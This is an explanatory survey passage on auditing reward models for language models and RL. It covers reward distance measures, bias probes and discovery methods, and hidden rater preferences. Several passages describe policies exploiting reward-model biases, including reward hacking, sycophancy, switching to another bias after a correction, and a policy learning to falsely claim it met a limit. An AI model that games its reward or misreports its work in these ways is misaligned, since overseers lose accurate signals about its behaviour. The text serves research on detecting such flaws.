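EPIC samples the start and end of a step independently, so it evaluates the learned reward on steps that can't happen. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10-by-10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable steps, though an agent that moves only to neighboring squares can take fewer than 400. Data from real behavior includes no impossible steps, such as a robot teleporting across a room, so a reward learned from that data gives arbitrary outputs for them.

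Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore draw next states from a model of the environment. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) changes the cleaning step to

$$R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ one that could follow s′. The last term still pairs some states that can't follow each other, but they are usually close together.

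They tested DARD in a task where an agent has to avoid bouncing balls, and in Reacher, the simulated arm from earlier. The distances here come from random runs:

| Task and learned reward | EPIC | DARD | Intended return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls, numerical labels | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing balls, preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, numerical labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
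| Reacher, preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

Training on the intended reward gave 9.6 with the bouncing balls and 82.4 in Reacher. With the bouncing balls, two good rewards looked almost unrelated to the intended one under EPIC. In Reacher, EPIC placed the much worse reward closer to the intended one. DARD ranked the rewards correctly in both environments, but its values are hard to interpret on their own. A reward with a distance of 0.064 produced a bad policy, while the good Reacher reward had a distance of 0.184 on expert runs.

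DARD needs an accurate model of the environment, and the environment has to stay roughly the same. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works poorly when all the steps available from a state have nearly the same reward, as with a robot that moves a tiny distance at a time. Small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison. Nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD.

DARD also compares rewards only a step or two ahead. In the three-state example, the DARD distance is 0.063, which is no more of a warning than the EPIC distance, because neither accounts for how often the agent can collect each reward.

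### Bounds in both directions

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) takes the whole future into account. In one version, Skalse and colleagues turn the earlier advantage test into a distance. They divide each reward's advantages under the reference policy by their norm, so that scale doesn't matter, and measure the distance between the results.

For the three-state example, let the reference policy choose its actions at random, with γ = 0.99:

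| Action | Intended advantage | Learned advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Try to leave the common state | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| Stay in the middle state | −1.26 | +0.68 |
| Move on to the goal | +1.26 | −0.68 |
| Any action at the goal | 0 | 0 |

After scaling, the two columns are almost exact opposites. The STARC distance is 0.99 out of a possible 1, compared with about 0.06 for EPIC and DARD.

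Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds. Write J(π) for the expected intended return of policy π, and d for the distance. If the learned reward rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then switching from π₁ to π₂ costs at most

$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\,d.$$

There is also always a pair of policies for which the loss is at least L times the same range times d, where U and L are positive constants for a given environment. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties must lie between two fixed multiples of STARC, so the correct distance is essentially unique in this sense.

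This is because each reward defines a direction in the space of achievable visit counts, and the worst-case loss grows with the angle between the two directions.

The theorem proves that U exists, but U may be large. An auditor who measures a distance of 0.05 still has to work out U before promising anything about a policy. The constant factors that relate different versions of STARC can also be large.

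They criticize EPIC partly because its bound compares a policy's loss with the reward's norm. Suppose the best and worst policies differ by 6 and a policy loses 5. That is most of what it could lose, but if the norm is 1,000, the loss is only 0.5% of the norm. They prove that EPIC can't bound the loss as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. They also prove that EPIC can be positive for rewards that rank all policies alike, so a large EPIC distance doesn't show that anything is wrong.

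This second objection is weaker if the environment may change. Two rewards that differ only on steps that are impossible in one building could differ on steps that are possible in another. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to hold for any dynamics, while STARC's result applies to one environment at a time.

Skalse and colleagues tested how well these distances track regret, using 49,152 pairs of random rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance built in the same way. Changing how STARC measures size and distance raised its correlation to 0.873. This is good evidence that STARC tracks regret better on average. But these correlations pool pairs of all kinds, and an auditor usually compares learned rewards that are all fairly close to the intended one.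 The correlation could be lower among those rewards.

In larger environments, auditors have to estimate STARC from samples, and the estimates can be far off. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues measured the distance from the intended reward to several others, on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| Intended reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| Intended reward plus a smaller reward for a second target | 1.26 |
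| Random | 1.38 |
| Negative of the intended reward | 1.71 |

The estimates are in the right order, but the true distance in the first row is 0. They think the estimate is too high because it adds up absolute errors, so noise can't cancel. Such an estimate could help choose between rewards, but an auditor couldn't use it in a regret bound.

STARC also requires the value of the reference policy from every state, and Nyanhongo and colleagues object that computing these values can take nearly as much computation as training a policy. They propose a distance that needs less computation and works better than EPIC and DARD on small samples of steps. Their tests on games and medical records mostly checked whether the distance could be used to identify rewards that came from the same agent, rather than whether it predicted regret.

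### Applying the distances without a known reward

All three step-based distances compare a learned reward with the intended one, which designers usually don't have. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an auditor build a stand-in for the intended reward. If the stand-in is within ε of the intended reward, any learned reward's distance from the intended one is at most ε plus its distance from the stand-in. But with ε = 0.1, the auditor can never certify a distance below 0.1, and in the example above a distance of 0.1 gave a useless bound of 1,600. Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing reward models with each other and trusting the largest cluster, which fails if most of the models learned the same mistake from similar data.

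The distances may so far have been more useful in theory, where a proof can use any function as the intended reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) used STARC to show that slightly wrong assumptions about how people act can lead to very large errors in a reward inferred from their behavior.

No one seems to have published measurements of EPIC, DARD or STARC distances for the reward models used to train language models. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such distances for datasets that contain the intended reward. Researchers may choose simpler measures even when they have that reward. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) tried to recover the reward behind a language model trained to avoid toxic text. It had a known reward to compare with, and it reported accuracy and correlation.

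The closest case is *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which uses the model CLIP to score images by how well they match a written goal. These rewards depend only on the state, so EPIC again reduces to a plain correlation. The paper concludes that if the intended reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the quality of the resulting policy depends entirely on that correlation. This conclusion is too strong. If the intended rewards in the three-state example are changed to 0, 0 and 1 and the learned ones to 0, 0.1 and 1, the correlation is 0.996, but the best policy for the learned reward stays in the middle state and never reaches the goal.

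For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, EPIC is a poor fit. It draws actions without regard to the state, so it would have the reward model score an answer about kidney stones as a reply to a question about Python. STARC works better here. Subtracting the value of a prompt just means subtracting the reference policy's average score on it. If the auditor also weights answers by how often that policy writes them, the distance becomes

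$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r_{\text{within}}}{2}},$$

where r_within is the within-prompt correlation. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, would have a distance of 0.60, not far below the 0.71 of an unrelated score. An auditor can therefore get most of what STARC offers from a measure that is already familiar, provided a trusted scorer can stand in for the intended reward.

Coverage remains the main obstacle. With best-of-n, the coverage constant can't exceed n, but reinforcement learning has no such limit. If training settles on an answer that the original policy produced once in a million samples, the constant is about a million, and no correlation that an auditor could realistically measure would make the bound useful.

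## How can auditors find faulty regions that nobody listed in advance?

Auditors can have software propose features that might affect the score, look for answers on which the reward and the policy disagree, or divide the test data into many slices and look for bad ones. These searches find faults that nobody had listed, but each finds only certain kinds. None can trace a fault to something the data doesn't record, such as which rater gave each label.

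### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest test starts with a suspicion, for example that a reward model favors long answers. The auditor edits an answer to change only that feature, then checks whether the score changes. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) ran such tests on five reward models, four of them recent and one an older model based on DeBERTa.

One test for length bias used three answers to each of a set of school math questions: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477. A model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, padded or not. The DeBERTa model barely distinguished the unpadded correct answer from the incorrect one, but usually preferred the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite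 bias and chose the incorrect answer more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, which seems to have created a preference for short ones.

All five models also rated a blunt wrong answer above the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with that hedge.

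In another test, the user's message suggested an answer. Fein and colleagues used only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion:

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

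The first column should be 0% and the second 100%. The DeBERTa model abandoned the right answer 40% of the time even when the user had suggested that answer, so much of its apparent sycophancy may be erratic scoring. The AllenAI model's pattern looks much more like deference to the user.

Some of these biases are easy to reduce. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers h, its internal representation, and computes the score from h. Fein and colleagues took the difference between the average representations of long and short answers, scaled it to length 1 to get a direction p, and replaced h with h − (p·h)p, which removes everything along that direction. This reduced the biases for length and hedging, and for some models the bias for an answer's position in a list. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point. The same method couldn't reduce agreement with users'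 wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

Controlled edits can test only the features someone thinks of, and they rarely change just one thing. A rewrite that makes an answer almost three times as long may also add a mistake or make the result harder to find, so part of a lower score may be deserved.

### Letting software propose the features

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to suggest what a reward model is responding to. This explainer reads two answers to a prompt, one scored higher than the other, and proposes features that might account for the gap. Another language model then adds a proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The researchers use both passing and failing explanations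 to train the explainer.

With the reward model FsfairX, 48% of the best explainer's proposals passed both halves of the test, compared with 32% before this training and 36% for GPT-4o. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, 25% would pass. An auditor should therefore treat a single explanation as a guess that still needs testing.

In 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues found six suspicious preferences after filtering out explanations that failed. The model appeared to reward padding, formal language, repetition of the user's details, mentions of neighboring topics, assertive wording, and precise-looking ranges of uncertainty. An auditor might not have thought of the last one, especially after seeing that reward models tend to give hedging lower scores. A phrase like "80–90% confidence" may raise a response's score where plain doubt doesn't.

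They then wrote these features into rejected answers and trained the reward model to keep scoring those answers lower. The reward model's score on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so the discovered biases account for only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points. The method starts from differences between existing answers, so it can't find a fault in behavior the policy hasn't produced yet.

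*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for shortcuts in the data instead. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns as short pieces of code, such as a test for whether an answer has more than a certain number of list items. The software checks whether each pattern is associated with the labels, then repeats the check on held-out data.

The strongest pattern on RewardBench 2 was in the safety questions, where answers containing an apologetic refusal had 161 times the odds of being preferred as answers without one. In another part of the benchmark, length and formatting tended to mark the rejected answers. The refusal pattern isn't necessarily an error, because refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. But a reward model that simply gave apologies high scores could get many of the safety questions right, so high accuracy there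 is weaker evidence that the model can detect danger.

Ravuru and Srivastava had no reward model in this experiment, so they found shortcuts that a model could take but couldn't check whether any model takes them. In their tests on text classifiers, they also edited the patterns out and checked whether the predictions changed. One pattern raised the odds of a label tenfold in the data, yet neither classifier relied on it. The method also can't find faults that a simple piece of code can't express, such as a preference for bad arguments. In the part of RewardBench 2 about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns survived, which could mean either that there are no shortcuts or that simple code can't express them.

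### Probing for separate qualities

MRMBench, the benchmark in *Probing Preference Representations*, leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a small classifier on the model's internal representation h to predict human labels for one quality at a time. The six qualities are harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

The reward model UltraRM-13B averaged 74.4% on the easier version, slightly better than an ordinary chat model of the same size (73.5%). But on harmlessness it scored 54.5%, while the chat model scored 78.1%. A much smaller reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, also scored exactly 54.5% on harmlessness, which suggests that both classifiers gave the more common label every time.

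A failed probe is more informative than a successful one. If a classifier can't detect harmfulness from h, the score probably doesn't reflect it, because the score is a weighted sum of the same numbers. But suppose h has two entries, one for correctness and one for harm, with weights of 1 and 0 in the score. A probe would detect harm perfectly even though harm has no effect on the score. To find out whether the score depends on a quality, an auditor still has to vary that quality and check whether the score changes.

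### Checking a judge's reasons

Some AI judges write out their reasons before giving a verdict, so an auditor can compare those reasons with people's. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split experts' explanations into separate points and asked 19 language models for a verdict and their top reasons. Another language model then matched the two lists one to one. Their measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of the experts' points that the judge also makes.

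In one example, an expert compared two sets of ads for an app called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters per ad. The expert preferred the second set, partly because the first exceeded the limit and never named the app. OpenAI's o3-mini also preferred the second set, but because its heading said "Under 100 Characters" and it used emojis. o3-mini made none of the expert's four points, while the larger model o3 made three. Across the benchmark, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency, which measures how well a model's reasons match the expert's, was almost 50% lower. A policy trained on o3-mini's verdicts could learn to claim that it had kept to a limit when it hadn't.

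Even the best models had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that correct verdicts came with flawed critiques 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller judge. A judge choosing between two options is right half the time by guessing. Correct answers with flawed reasoning were very rare in math problems, where faulty reasoning seldom produces the right number.

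These figures may overstate the problem, because a valid reason that the expert didn't write down earns no credit. They may also understate it, because a judge can state good reasons that had no influence on its verdict. The method also doesn't work for reward models that output only a number.

### Searching where reward and policy disagree

Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for answers that the reward model rates very differently from what the policy's own probabilities would suggest. They sample several answers to a prompt before reinforcement learning and give each one a conflict score:

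$$\mathrm{PACS}(x,y)=\left|\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}-\frac{\log\pi(y\mid x)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|$$

Here μ and σ are the means and standard deviations over the sampled answers. An answer with a reward 1.5 standard deviations above average and a log-probability 1 standard deviation below average has a conflict score of 2.5. The researchers ask for new labels on prompts where the average conflict is high and Kendall's tau between the two rankings is low.

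A conflict between the reward model and the policy can mean that the reward model has learned something the policy hasn't, or that neither has learned enough to handle the case. In one example of the latter, a reward model with no training on environmental harm gave a high score to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals.

To test the search, Liu and colleagues trained a policy and a reward model on mostly different categories of harm, or on mostly different data about helpfulness. They then refitted the reward model with new labels from a trusted model and trained the policy on it. The table gives the trusted model's ratings of the resulting policies, for the strictest conflict threshold:

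| New labels | Harm (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Randomly chosen answers | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| The same number of high-conflict answers | −2.90 | 3.36 |

High-conflict labels also beat random ones at looser thresholds, but random labels worked worse when there were more of them, with a harm score of 2.27 at the loosest threshold. More labels should have helped, so something else affected these results, and the size of the benefit from high-conflict labels is uncertain.

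The search misses mistakes that the reward model and the policy share. If a policy often flatters users and the reward model scores flattery highly, both terms are high and the conflict score is close to zero. Yet common, well-rewarded errors are the ones that gradient training exploits first. The search works better for answers that are rare and overrated, which are a particular danger in best-of-n selection. Long answers also have low total probabilities, so a long answer with a high score can look like a conflict just because it is long.

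### Corrections that move the problem

Suppose an auditor finds a bias and a designer removes it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that the policy may then exploit a different bias. They trained a small Llama model with a strong reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token in an answer:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
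| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so an auditor who used only that test would have considered the length penalty a success. The penalty discourages hedges because they add words, and reward models already tend to prefer confident answers.

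A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose the features of the original policy's answers follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features with weights g. Training with a KL penalty of strength β then shifts the average features by Σg/β. If the designer lowers the weight on length by δ, average confidence changes by

$$-\frac{\delta}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\text{confidence}).$$

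If shorter answers tend to be more confident, the covariance between length and confidence is negative, and confidence rises even though the designer never changed the weight on confidence. If both features are measured in standard deviations, their correlation is −0.4 and δ/β = 1, confidence rises by 0.4 standard deviations.

The covariance in this formula is computed over the policy's answers and can differ from the covariance in the auditor's test set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that auditors therefore can't tell from a fixed test set whether a correction worked. They construct four original policies with identical test data and corrected rewards. Training improves the first policy without side effects, improves the second but increases a different bias, makes the third worse by shifting to another bias, and makes the fourth worse without such a shift. Even an auditor who knew the intended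 reward of every test answer couldn't tell these cases apart.

In a re-examination using five reward models, an earlier method for removing length bias cut the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, all four recent models ended up favoring shorter ones, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction.

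Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend using the corrected reward in best-of-n selection or a short training run, measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers, and repeating the test with a second, unrelated language model. Even then, the policy could be exploiting a feature that nobody measured.

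### How many bad slices appear by chance?

An auditor can also divide the test data by topic, length, language or type of user and compute the accuracy in each slice. With enough slices, some will have low accuracy by chance.

Suppose there are 200 slices with 50 comparisons each, and the reward model's true accuracy is 80% in all of them. A slice falls below 65% if the model gets 32 or fewer comparisons right, which has a probability of

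$$\sum_{k=0}^{32}\binom{50}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{50-k}\approx 0.0063.$$

The expected number of such slices is 200 × 0.0063, or about 1.25. If the slices don't overlap, the chance of at least one is about 72%. With only 20 comparisons per slice, the expected number rises to 6.4.

The slices of 50 that fall below 65% by chance have an average measured accuracy of about 63%, even though their true accuracy is 80%. An auditor who uses the same data to pick the worst slices and to report their accuracy will therefore exaggerate the problem.

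The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the allowed chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, each slice has to meet a threshold of 0.05/200 = 0.00025. The auditor then flags a slice only if it has 28 or fewer correct comparisons. This misses many real faults, so it is often better to take new comparisons from the suspicious slices and test those slices again:

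| Rule | Expected false alarms in 200 good slices | Chance of catching a slice with 60% true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65% once | 1.25 | 76% |
| Bonferroni correction | 0.02 | 33% |
| Below 65% twice, the second time on 50 fresh comparisons | 0.008 | 58% |

Retesting the failed slices on fresh data has two advantages over the Bonferroni correction. The auditor needs new labels only for those few slices, and the estimate of their accuracy is unbiased if the auditor reports only the second result.

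If many slices are bad, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. For each slice, the auditor computes a p-value, the chance of a result at least that bad if the slice's true accuracy were 80%, and sorts the slices from the smallest p-value to the largest. The auditor then finds the last position k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/200, and flags every slice up to that position. For independent slices, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among flagged slices to at most 5%. For example, a slice with 31 correct comparisons has a p-value of 0.0025. The procedure wouldn't flag one such slice alone, but if eleven slices do that badly, it flags all of them, because 0.05 × 11/200 = 0.00275. Ravuru and Srivastava use both this procedure and held-out data to filter their patterns.

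With any of these corrections, the auditor has to count every slice tried, including those that looked fine and don't appear in the report.

### When a low slice isn't a fault

If a slice's accuracy stays low on fresh data, the gap is probably real, but a flaw in the reward model may not be the cause. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor usually performs differently across groups, because the groups contain different mixes of cases.

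Suppose annotators' labels are predictable 90% of the time for pairs with a clear winner and 60% of the time for close pairs. If two thirds of the pairs in the test set have a clear winner, the best possible accuracy is 80%. If only a fifth of the pairs on legal questions do, the best possible accuracy there is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%, so a reward model that gets 66% on legal questions is doing as well as any model could.

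Pfohl and colleagues recommend comparing the slice with the whole dataset, reweighted to have the same mix of cases. Here the reweighted accuracy is also 66%, so the mix explains the entire gap. This shows that the reward model is no worse on legal questions than on similar questions elsewhere, but it could still be poor on both. The comparison would come out the same if annotators' choices on close pairs could be predicted 85% of the time and the model still got only 60% right.

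Data selection can cause a worse problem. Suppose users split evenly between preferring cautious and blunt legal answers, but those who prefer blunt answers are three times as likely to submit a comparison. Blunt answers then win 75% of the logged comparisons. A reward model that always favors them gets 75% agreement on the legal slice, although it would match the preferences of only half of all users. The auditor can't detect this from the log alone, and has to know, or assume, how people came to submit their comparisons.

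### Raters with hidden differences

Slicing also requires a recorded variable to slice by. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity and whether the instructions asked for the more helpful answer or the safer one.

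They prove that a reward model fitted to such pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a random rater prefers the answer to one of the alternatives. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
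| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B has the highest Borda count, although most raters prefer A. If every pair gets equally many comparisons, the Bradley-Terry fit scores A at about 1.24, B at 1.55 and C at 0. A policy that maximizes this reward will write B.

The reason lies in the loss function. At its minimum, the derivative with respect to each answer's score is zero, which means that

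$$\sum_{b\ne a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_{b\ne a}P(a\succ b).$$

The fitted model must therefore predict the right total wins for each answer, but it can still be wrong about individual pairs. For B, the predicted total is 0.58 + 0.82 = 1.40, which matches the actual total of 0.40 + 1.00. The predicted total increases with an answer's score, so answers that win more often overall get higher scores.

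An auditor would see that this reward model agrees with 67% of the labels and might blame careless raters for the rest, but the ranking A, B, C would have agreed with 73%. The model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. The auditor can notice this error only if many people compare the same two answers.

The winner of a Borda count can also depend on which other answers were compared. If nobody had compared anything with C, A would have won. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which raising a third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% changes which answer comes first, even with unlimited data. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters also have a reason to lie. In the table, if slightly more than a third of A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, A would overtake B.

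Comparisons also don't show how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If 80% of users lose 1 point from reading about the grants and 20% gain 20 points, including the information raises the average benefit by 3.2 points. The learned reward will still favor leaving it out, because users prefer the answer without it in 80% of the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons.

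Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a method that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution is a sign of hidden context. On a dataset that mixed labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, the method detected the conflict between the two. Penalizing answers with uncertain scores also made the reward model much less likely to prefer harmful answers when given jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. An auditor can use the method to find where labels conflict, but not to identify which raters are on which side.

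*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) infers a hidden variable for each user and makes both the reward and the policy depend on it. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats each group's preferences as a separate goal and looks for policies that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another.

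Shirali and colleagues keep a single policy for everyone but use some information about the raters. If Δ is the difference in reward between two answers for a given rater, and Δ̄ is its average over raters, the share of raters who prefer the first answer is approximately

$$\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta).$$

Standard fitting ignores the second term, which depends on how much raters differ. To estimate it, designers need at least two comparisons from the same person, and an anonymous rater number next to each label would be enough to link them. An auditor could also use these rater numbers to check whether the reward model's errors fall mostly on a few raters.
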